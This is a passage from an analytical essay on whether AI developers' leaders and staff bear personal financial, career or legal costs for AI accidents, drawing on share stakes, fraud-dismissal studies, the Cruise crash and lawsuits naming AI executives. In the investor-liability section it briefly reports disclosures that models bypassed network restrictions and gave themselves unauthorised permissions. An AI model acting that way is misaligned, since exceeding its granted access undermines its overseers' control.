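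Rao can buy shares from his 2024 grant at $1.30 each, and Amodei can buy shares from his 2025 grant at $2.38. These prices are so far below the $83 in the example that the options gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. In the example, an option with a fixed price of $2.38 would be worth $87.62 after the careful launch and $82.62 on average after the early one, so its owner would prefer the careful launch by the same $5 as a shareholder. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Rao received more options in February 2026 at $17.66, also far below the listing price. Anthropic's existing executive options therefore give little extra reward for risk unless the share price collapses, though new options at the current market price would give much more.

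### Who can sell, and when

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares even before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each. Sloan notes that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, took part in company-arranged share sales in June 2025 and April 2026.

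At the listing, each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. No other existing holders sold shares in the offering. Each founder sold only 1.4% of their holding, so the sale barely reduced their financial interest in the company's long-term value. But the cash was enough to keep each of them extremely rich even if their remaining shares became worthless.

The founders now face a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a fixed period. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that theirs ends after 365 days or just after Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first. About halfway through, they may sell up to 29% of the shares it covers. Even if Amodei sold all he could, he would still have around 70% of his pre-listing shares until the lock-up ended. His horizon weight for an accident in the first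 year should therefore be higher than the one half in the example. The lock-up will have ended by 2029, so it doesn't ensure that he would still hold any shares if an accident happened then.

Employees can sell sooner. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic's first quarterly results. After that, most have to use trading plans, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many employees.

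The trading plans make it harder for an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw to sell her shares immediately. But 60 days is short compared with the time an AI system may be in use before it causes a serious accident. An engineer who expects to sell most of her shares during 2027 has little financial reason to worry about harm in 2030, unless she expects to receive many more shares in the meantime.

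Ordinary movements in the share price may also make a liability loss hard to notice. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 9.1% the next, during a wider fall in technology shares. International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net Worth* puts Amodei's loss that day at $2.17 billion. His part of a $10 billion liability payment would be $130 million, about a seventeenth of that day's loss. If the payment became public on a similar day, even he might struggle to tell how much of the fall it had caused.

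### Pledges to charity

All seven founders have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, but Sloan notes that the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Exame's *Ele cofundou a dona do Claude e tem só 1,6% da empresa* (2026) reports that other employees have pledged shares too and that Anthropic has said it will match their donations.

If Amodei valued only the money he kept, his effective stake would fall from 1.3% to 0.26%. He would then gain $130,000 from the tests in the example and lose $19.5 million from the delay, which is still a ratio of 150 to 1. If he valued the money he gave to charity as much as the money he kept, the pledge would not change his effective stake. Either way, the pledge would not make his shares an incentive for safety.

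The pledge could still affect his decision by making money matter less to him than his reputation or his fear of doing harm. Great wealth can do the same, since another $100 million may mean little to someone who has $20 billion. But a founder who plans to spend the money on causes he considers urgent may want it very much. Someone who gives shares away early also has less at stake in an accident years from now, because a charity that has already sold them will not bear the loss.

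### Leaders with no shares, or with very large targets

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, still had no direct stake in the company in late 2026. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now regrets turning one down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose own stake is worth nearly $30 billion, had advised him to accept it. Altman's reported salary is about $76,000, and most of his wealth comes from investments in other companies.

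Altman owns no OpenAI shares, so he neither gains through them from extra tests nor loses through them from a delay. Liability therefore can't reach him through a shareholding, but he also lacks a strong financial reason to launch early. His other motives, such as his standing in the industry or his own view of the risks, don't have to compete with that reason. His lack of shares doesn't show whether he cares more or less about safety than Brockman does.

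Most of the people around Altman are in a different position. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI has arranged larger share sales for its employees than Anthropic did while it was private. OpenAI is still unlisted, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff to expect one in 2027. Employees who plan to sell soon after the listing could lose a lot of money if an accident happened shortly before it. If the accident happened several years later, many of them might have few shares left.

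Elon Musk has a different kind of incentive at SpaceX, which builds rockets and develops the Grok models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that SpaceX has promised him additional shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Like an option, this award rewards success and takes nothing away for failure. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026, so a $10 billion liability payment would hardly change his chance of reaching the target. But Musk already owns many SpaceX shares, which would lose value after an accident. Because the award also requires putting a million people on Mars, it is probably a weak reason to release any particular AI model early.

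## Do executives lose their jobs, pay or reputation after corporate misconduct?

An executive who owns no shares in his company, like Altman at OpenAI, can still lose his job, bonus or reputation after an accident. Most research on whether this happens is about financial fraud, because American regulators publish the names of the people they hold responsible for fraud, and such a clear list rarely exists for accidents.

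### Who leaves after accounting fraud

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible for false company accounts in enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Many also lost money on their shares or paid fines. About 28% faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

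The 93% figure has no comparison group, and managers also leave companies for ordinary reasons. If 12% left each year without any scandal, almost half would be gone after five years. But ordinary turnover can't explain so many outright dismissals.

Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999), in *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud*, reached a very different result. They asked whether companies suspected of or charged with fraud replaced more of their senior managers and directors than other companies did. They found some sign of this in simple comparisons, but it disappeared once they took account of other features of the companies. For example, a company with poor results may be quicker both to replace its managers and to falsify its accounts, so the fraud may not be why the managers lost their jobs.

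Jonathan Karpoff co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible. The later paper covers fewer than three culprits per case. Suppose a company has 20 senior managers and directors, and three of them leave in an ordinary year. If it also dismisses two culprits, five leave. If half of the companies under suspicion did nothing wrong and lose only the usual three, the average across all of them is four. A researcher could easily miss the difference between three and four, even though every culprit lost their job.

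The 93% may also overstate the risk a wrongdoer faces, because it leaves out everyone who escaped detection. Regulators probably also find it easier to build a case against someone whose company has already blamed and dismissed him.

Other researchers have studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2006) compared companies that announced restatements in 1997 or 1998 with others of similar age, size and industry. At least one top manager left within two years at 60% of the restating companies, against 35% of the others. Managers who left restating companies also had worse job prospects afterward. *A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement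 as their counterparts at matched companies. Directors were about 70% more likely to leave.

These comparisons show better than the 93% figure how much a scandal raises an executive's risk of losing their job. They may understate the risk for guilty managers, since some restatements correct honest mistakes. But they suggest that many top executives at troubled companies keep their jobs.

### When misconduct pays even after discovery

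In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) estimated what top executives gained and lost from serious accounting misconduct between 2003 and 2015. They used 37 enforcement cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American share markets, 100 class-action lawsuits by investors, and 100 restatements followed by especially sharp falls in share price. The gains include bonuses and profits on shares that executives received while the accounts were false. The losses include fines, lost pay and the fall in the value of the executives' shares, minus any severance payment and earnings from a new job.

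Companies fired only 39% of the executives when the misconduct came to light. Of those fired, 64% found new work, usually at small private companies. The average executive gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million from its discovery, but 25.9% gained more than they lost. Only 7% of this group lost their jobs around the time of the discovery. They also owned fewer shares, so the fall in the share price hurt them less.

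Several things probably explain why 39% is so far below 93%. Amiram and colleagues looked for dismissals when the news broke, not by the end of a long investigation. They left out people under criminal investigation, who are presumably among the most likely to lose their jobs. And nobody had explicitly alleged fraud in the restatement cases. Proof seems to matter a lot, since 32.1% of executives in the restatement cases ended up better off, but only 2.7% of those in the SEC cases did. All these figures depend on judgments about what each person would otherwise have earned, and Amiram and colleagues warn readers to use them with caution.

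Damage to an executive's career may account for little of what he loses, as one of their cases shows. The SEC charged the finance chief of OCZ Technology with accounting fraud. He lost an estimated $7.1 million when his shares fell in value, $404,000 in future earnings from losing his job, and $130,000 in fines and repaid profits, so the loss on his shares was more than 17 times his lost earnings.

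For an executive with a smaller stake, the risk of dismissal can matter about as much as the loss on her shares, or more. In the fictitious dairy case, extra tests would have cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, which was worth $20,000 to the executive through her shares. Suppose that dismissal would cost her $5 million in pay, after subtracting what she could earn elsewhere. If the company dismissed her after 39% of such accidents, the tests would save her another $19,500 on average. If it dismissed her after 93% of them, that would rise to $46,500.

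Her career could therefore matter to her at least as much as her shares. But the two together are worth much less to her than the $200,000 bonus for launching on time. Her shares also make her bear $15,000 of the tests' cost, so her net gain from the tests through her shares is only $5,000. Even with a 93% chance of dismissal, she would prefer the tests to the bonus only if she stood to lose more than about $21 million in pay.

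### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

In the enforcement cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, executives were more likely to be dismissed when the misconduct had cost shareholders more. An executive's chance of keeping her job after an accident may therefore depend on how much the accident costs the company, which seems to depend on who the victims are.

When investors learn that a company has lied to them, its share price usually falls by far more than legal penalties can explain. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and lost reputation cost more than 7.5 times as much. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, another 36 cents in expected legal penalties,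 and $2.71 in reputation. The loss in reputation is a loss of future income, because customers buy less from a company they distrust, and lenders and suppliers demand better terms.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, made a similar estimate for companies that broke environmental laws. They estimated each company's reputational loss by subtracting its fines, damages and clean-up costs from the fall in its market value. For example, if the share price of a $10 billion company falls by 1%, its market value falls by $100 million. If the company expects to pay $95 million in fines and clean-up costs, the estimated reputational loss is $5 million.

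Shareholders' losses after environmental violations were about as large as the legal penalties, so there was little sign that reputation suffered. According to the investment firm Mirova's summary of the study, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Fines were documented for only 148 of them, so much of the result depends on a minority of the cases. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result with the original data and also found no significant loss of reputation on average in more recent cases.

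The usual explanation is that pollution mostly harms people who are not the polluter's customers. A steel buyer can still expect good steel after learning that a mill has poisoned a river, but not after learning that it has faked its strength tests.

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides whom they harm, so it helps to compare cases with different victims under a single regulator. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) did this for British financial companies in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine. They found no such loss when it had harmed only third parties.

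Harm to customers does not always damage a company's reputation. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that drug and car recalls cost shareholders far more than the direct expense of the recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of such losses. Both papers measure shareholder losses, not whether anyone lost a job.

*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) examines chief executives' pay and turnover after cyberattacks. Attacks that exposed customers' financial information cost shareholders much more than the company's direct expenses. Boards responded by cutting chief executives' bonuses, but the study found no clear increase in turnover. A board may reasonably treat a chief executive as partly a victim when criminals attack the company, but it would have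 less reason to do so if the company's own product caused the harm.

Reputation therefore seems to protect customers and investors better than strangers, which fits Shavell's account of why liability matters most for strangers. Without liability, the board may also have little reason to dismiss anyone for harming strangers. This last point is an inference, because the environmental studies did not follow the executives. A board may also dismiss someone over a death that barely moves the share price.

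An AI accident is more likely to drive away a developer's customers if it reveals a fault that could affect them. The people who drank the contaminated milk were the dairy's customers, not the developer's, but the accident showed that the developer's agent misreads alarms, so other food companies would hesitate to buy it. Now suppose a criminal used the same developer's model to break into a hospital that had never bought anything from the developer. A law firm that uses the model to summarise contracts would learn little about the quality of its summaries. The developer could therefore lose fewer customers than it did over the milk, even though the hospital might be worse off than the dairy. The developer's executives would then have less to fear, unless the hospital could make the developer pay.

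### Founders keep their posts more often

Founders run several AI developers, and boards are less likely to remove founders than other chief executives. *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms* (Leone and Liu, 2010) compared 96 newly public companies that had disclosed accounting irregularities with similar companies that had not. After irregularities, 29% of founder chief executives left, compared with 49% of other chief executives.

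Finance chiefs were more likely to lose their jobs when a founder stayed on as chief executive. According to the accounting news site Going Concern, about 18% of finance chiefs kept their jobs when a founder stayed on, compared with about 46% when another chief executive did. Leone and Liu found that regulators were less likely to pursue the finance chiefs whom founders' companies had fired, and that these people found new jobs more easily. This suggests that some of them took the blame for others, rather than that founders' companies simply had worse finance chiefs.

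Leone and Liu describe a finance chief at GMH Community Trust who wrote to the board in 2006 about pressure from his boss to use aggressive accounting. The audit committee found no wrongdoing. The company decided to fire him on the same day it decided to restate its earnings. An engineer who asks in writing for more safety tests might fear similar treatment, since her request would embarrass the executive who refused it.

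Founders also seem safer after ordinary business failures. Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha, in *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover*, studied 484 changes of chief executive between 2000 and 2015. Boards dismissed chief executives for poor performance, but were less likely to dismiss founders for it. Having a founder elsewhere on the executive or supervisory board also made dismissal less likely.

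A founder may keep his job because he controls many votes, because he chose the directors, or because the company would do worse without him. The last reason can protect him even when the board is independent. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a co-founder, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not claim that he had caused an accident. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

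Founders can still lose a lot of money if their shares fall in value. But if they can shift the blame to subordinates, the person most at risk of being fired may be someone like a head of safety, who may have little say over the launch date.

### Dismissal below the top

For employees below the top, the best evidence on rehiring comes from American financial advisers, whose customer complaints and disciplinary records are public. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 48% lost or left their jobs within a year of misconduct, compared with 19% ordinarily. Of those who left after misconduct, 44% had another job in the industry within a year.

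Out of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, 52 stayed with their employer and another 21 found work at a competitor within a year. The companies that hired these advisers tended to pay less and to already employ more people with records of misconduct. Dismissal therefore hurt the advisers, but being rehired by competitors softened the punishment. About a third of advisers with misconduct on record had offended more than once.

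AI engineers have no comparable public record. A new employer may never learn that a candidate skipped a test, particularly if her old company didn't put its suspicions in writing. Misconduct is also harder to define for engineers, because an engineer who runs only the usual tests may not be breaking any recognised rule.

Employees can also lose their jobs when a company shrinks after a scandal, whether or not they were careful. This gives an engineer some reason to prevent an accident, but in a large company her own care hardly changes the risk of one.

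### Cruise after its robotaxi crash

Executives at Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, lost their jobs after one of its AI-driven cars injured a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of failing to show officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation.

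Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and a co-founder, resigned in November, and his co-founder Daniel Kan left a day later. In December, another nine senior people from the legal, government affairs, operations and safety teams left after an initial review of Cruise's response to the crash. In the same week the company cut about a quarter of its staff, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with the crash or the response. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by General Motors and Cruise, later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

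The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. Executives had far more to fear from losing the permits, because Cruise could not run its business in California without them. A regulator that can withdraw permits can make harm to a stranger very expensive for a company, even if its customers are indifferent. Vogt was a founder, but he lacked the protection that founders often have because General Motors owned most of the company and paid for its losses.

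The departures show that an AI accident can end executives' careers at a company, but they are weaker evidence that executives are penalized for putting too little effort into safety before an accident. Much of the official criticism concerned what Cruise told regulators afterward. Executives at another company might conclude that they need to be more open after a crash, which is useful, but not that they need to test their cars for longer beforehand.

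Two of Cruise's leaders took senior roles at other companies after the crash. Vogt co-founded a household robotics company in 2024 and raised $150 million for it within months. Gil West, the chief operating officer, left in December and became chief executive of Hertz the following April.

### Are AI developers' staff easy to rehire?

There is no public record of a frontier developer dismissing or demoting an executive, or cutting anyone's pay, over the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Developers may have disciplined people privately. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish its top executives' pay each year, so outsiders could notice a large cut to an executive's bonus, but they would be much less likely to hear about an engineer who missed a promotion.

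Nobody has measured how quickly AI researchers find work after an accident, but skilled researchers are scarce, so a rival company has good reason to hire them anyway. It can also replace the unvested shares they lose when they leave.

Suppose the engineer in the dairy case could have run the missing tests herself, and the company would dismiss her after half of all such accidents. If dismissed, she would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares and a rival would give her new shares worth $1.5 million, leaving her $500,000 worse off. The tests cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so they would save her $2,500 on average, far more than the $40 she would gain through her existing shares. If the rival replaced the whole $2 million, the risk of dismissal would give her no financial reason to run the tests.

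## Can executives be held liable themselves, and who pays if they are?

A rival company that hires a dismissed executive can replace the shares she lost, but she still faces any lawsuit brought against her personally. American law allows such lawsuits in several ways, though most require proof of something worse than too little safety work. When an executive does lose or settle, someone else usually pays.

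### When an executive owes damages to the victims

An executive who personally commits, directs or takes part in a wrongful act can owe damages to the victims alongside the company, even if she was doing her job. She is not liable merely because she is an executive. In a negligence case, the victims must show that she owed them a duty of care, that she was less careful than a reasonable person in her position would have been, and that this caused their injuries.

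The executive in the fictitious dairy case did take part, because she refused the engineer's request for three more weeks of tests. But a negligence suit against her would run into the same problems of proof as one against the company. Strict liability for products removes the need to prove carelessness, but it generally applies to businesses that make and sell a product, not to their staff. Many safety decisions are also spread across more people than hers was. If a dozen managers each cut a day from the testing schedule, it is hard to say which of them caused a later accident.

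### The duty to oversee the company

Executives and directors also owe duties to the company, and shareholders can enforce those duties by suing on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company, not to the victims. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most.

In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court accepted that directors could be liable for failing to oversee whether their company obeyed the law. The state's supreme court later held that shareholders must prove either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either amounts to bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In 2023, a court ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers owe the same duty within their own areas of responsibility.

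The best-known successful claim, which resembles the dairy case, was against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company that caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Delaware's supreme court let the suit proceed in 2019 because the board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, although nothing mattered more to the business. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX. They settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

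A board can largely protect itself from such a claim by creating a safety committee and reading its reports, even if it then approves every launch on time. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to use the duty to punish directors for bad business risks that broke no law. That reluctance may now protect directors of the largest AI developers less, because since January 2026 California has required these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Directors who knew that their company was ignoring its framework would be tolerating a breach of the law.

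### Misleading investors, and orders from regulators

Investors can sue an executive who knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important. This liability covers what she tells them about safety, not how safe the product is. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe models bypassing network restrictions and giving themselves permissions they had not received. Such a warning will make it harder for investors to claim that the company hid the danger, and it costs far less than fixing the danger it describes.

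The rules are stricter for a prospectus. Anthropic's directors and the executives who signed its registration documents can owe damages for an important error in it, even if they did not intend to mislead, unless they can show that they investigated properly. This gives them a personal reason to describe the risks accurately, but only a weak reason to reduce those risks.

Regulators can also pursue individuals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can seek an order against an executive who took part in a company's deceptive or unfair practices or had the authority to control them. In 2023, it finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a data breach. The order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company he leads that collects data on more than 25,000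 people. Unlike dismissal, such an order can bind an executive in later jobs. But the FTC rarely seeks orders like this against executives, and its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 did not name Mark Zuckerberg as a defendant.

Regulators have imposed large financial penalties on individuals in accounting cases. Langevoort (2007), in *On Leaving Corporate Executives "Naked, Homeless and Without Wheels"*, cites Karpoff and colleagues' estimate that senior executives faced about $1.8 billion in fines and $8.64 billion in orders to repay gains between 1978 and 2006. Unlike falsifying accounts, cutting a testing schedule gives a regulator no clear wrong to punish and no measurable profit to take back.

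### Crimes

Prosecutors normally have to prove that an executive did something forbidden and had a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. A guilty state of mind is easier to prove when an executive hid a danger than when they failed to look for it. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of concealing a data breach from the FTC, rather than of failing to prevent it.

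The responsible corporate officer doctrine allows executives to be convicted of certain offences without proof of a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. He had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

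Blue Bell's former president, Paul Kruse, faced more serious charges of hiding the listeria from customers, but the jury could not agree on a verdict. In 2023, he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under food law and accepted a $100,000 fine. The doctrine applies only where a statute makes the harmful event itself a crime, as American food and drug law does. No American statute makes it a crime to release a dangerous AI model. In the dairy case, the dairy's president would therefore face more risk under the doctrine than anyone at the developer.

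Criminal law can also reach people with much less power than an executive. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### How the company protects its leaders

A company can put an exculpation clause in its charter to protect its leaders from personal liability for damages in some suits over careless decisions. Delaware has allowed such clauses for directors since 1986 and for senior officers since 2022. The officers' version covers only claims that shareholders bring for themselves, so an officer can still face a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, for carelessness. Neither version covers disloyalty, bad faith or claims by victims.

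Even without such a clause, courts rarely hold leaders liable for bad decisions made in good faith, with reasonable information and no conflict of interest. Spamann (2015), in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, argues that if lawsuits were free, making managers pay a fraction of the losses from bad decisions would improve their incentives, because a court's judgment adds information that a share price lacks. But litigation is expensive, courts find business decisions hard to assess, and managers of listed companies already have fairly good incentives through their shares.

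Spamann's argument is about how well managers serve shareholders. It is a weaker defence of the leniency when the victims are strangers who may never sue, because their losses then don't affect the share price. But shareholder suits would not correct this, because shareholders sue over what the company lost.

Indemnification is a company's promise to pay its leaders' legal costs and damages. Delaware allows it in suits by outsiders if the leader acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company. The company can also pay her lawyers during the case. In a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, the company can generally cover her legal costs but not a settlement or judgment, because that money would go back to the company.

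Directors' and officers' insurance pays claims against leaders when the company cannot, and reimburses the company when the company pays them itself. Policies exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a final court ruling that it occurred, so a defendant who settles first keeps her cover.

### Who pays in practice

Langevoort cites a 1995 study of settlements in investors' class actions, in which insurers paid 68.2% of the money, companies 31.4%, and individual defendants 0.4%. In the $3.18 billion settlement over false accounts at Cendant, the company paid $2.85 billion and no individual contributed.

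If individuals paid the same 0.4% of the developer's $450 million settlement in the dairy case, they would owe $1.8 million between them. Cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save them together $18,000 on average, while the executive's bonus for launching on time is $200,000. The study is old and covers a different kind of claim, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

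Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only 13 cases in the 25 years from 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid from their own pockets. Outside directors are board members who do not work for the company. Ten former Enron directors paid $13 million and twelve at WorldCom paid about $25 million, after both companies collapsed in accounting scandals.

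Directors typically paid personally only when the company was insolvent, it had too little insurance and the case against them was strong. Executives are more exposed because they make more of the decisions and are more likely to know about problems. But Langevoort finds a similar pattern among executives, who seem to have made large contributions only when the company was insolvent and they were under indictment, perhaps hoping for leniency. An ordinary accident would not create these conditions, but an AI accident large enough to bankrupt its developer could.

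### Why these insurers do little to prevent misconduct

An insurer that pays for leaders' mistakes has a reason to make them more careful. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers assess a company before setting its premium but do almost nothing afterward to monitor its leaders or change how they run it.

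The managers who choose the insurance policy are among those it protects, and they don't want an insurer telling them how to run the company. An insurer that tried could lose the customer to a competitor. Premiums vary with risk, but a somewhat higher premium is a small expense for a large company and costs its executives almost nothing.

### Do leaders' policies still cover AI?

In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause for directors' and officers' policies that excludes almost any claim connected with AI. There is no public count of how many directors' and officers' policies contain such a clause. Bloomberg Law reports 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed by mid-2026, but those were for general liability policies, which cover companies against claims for injury and property damage.

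An AI exclusion in a company's general liability policy can still affect an executive. A directors' and officers' policy normally excludes bodily injury, so an executive sued over contaminated milk would rely on the general liability policy, which usually covers the company's staff as well. If that policy excluded AI, an executive sued over an injury involving AI would depend on the company's promise to indemnify her. The company, rather than the insurer, would then pay most of the cost. She would have to pay only if the company was insolvent or could not legally cover her.

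### Meta's privacy settlement

Shareholders of Facebook, now Meta, began suing its leaders in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of users. In a derivative suit in Delaware, they accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers of letting the company violate an earlier privacy agreement with the FTC. They wanted the defendants to repay Meta more than $8 billion in fines and other costs, including the $5 billion FTC penalty.

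The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified, for $190 million, about 2.4% of the claim. Meta could not legally indemnify its leaders for such a payment, so the money had to come from them or their insurers, and the insurers appear to have paid it. Meta, which had bought the insurance, received the money. Even if Zuckerberg had paid the entire amount himself, it would have been less than a thousandth of his fortune of over $200 billion.

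The facts of the case were unusually favourable to the shareholders, because Facebook had made a formal agreement with a regulator and then paid a record fine for breaking it. A suit over an AI developer's decision to skip optional tests would start from a weaker position.

### Suits that name AI leaders

Families and regulators have begun to sue AI leaders by name, but the reported rulings concern where and when the cases can proceed, not whether the leaders are liable.

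Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the founders had personally written much of the model's code and had formed the company to avoid Google's safety rules. The founders replied that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but argued that it had jurisdiction because the company was merely the founders' alter ego.

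For that, Garcia had to show that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that caused the harm. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found in its *Order* (2025) that her allegations could conceivably support this. It refused to dismiss the founders for the time being so that Garcia could gather evidence, but allowed them to ask again after 90 days.

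The court left open whether it had jurisdiction over the founders, although Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, says the court ruled that it did because of their personal involvement. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the founders paid anything.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test a model before its launch, which would be close to what the executive in the dairy case did. The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, also lists ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors as defendants.

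A San Francisco Superior Court judge joined the case with 11 similar ones and paused them all until a new judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). The pause covered challenges to the complaints, which are usually a defendant's first chance to argue that he isn't personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more private suits that will probably join the group. No ruling on Altman's personal liability in these cases had become public by the end of 2026.

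A federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself has gone slightly further. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Altman, and certain employees and investors must defend it. But the dispute was about whether the federal case should give way to a parallel case in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge let both cases continue because they raised different questions about what caused each death.

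Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. The state's Attorney General later asked for an order stopping OpenAI and Altman from developing new models without independent approval (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*). The main ruling so far sent the case back to state court, again deciding only which court would hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

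Victims and families have filed separate federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and at least one suit names Altman. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss several of these suits.

Florida also opened a criminal investigation after the shooting, but Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* describes it as an investigation into the company. Some of the California families also accuse OpenAI of breaking criminal laws, but they do so in civil suits, where breaking a criminal law helps to prove negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits that cite a law against aiding suicide, one of which also cites manslaughter. No prosecutor is publicly known to have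 charged a frontier developer's leader over harm done by a model.

Not all plaintiffs sue individuals. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a court to halt dangerous frontier development, and they name only companies and OpenAI's foundation as defendants. Plaintiffs who want to change what a company does, or who want a payment only a company could afford, may gain little by also suing its chief executive.

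### What insurance cannot repay

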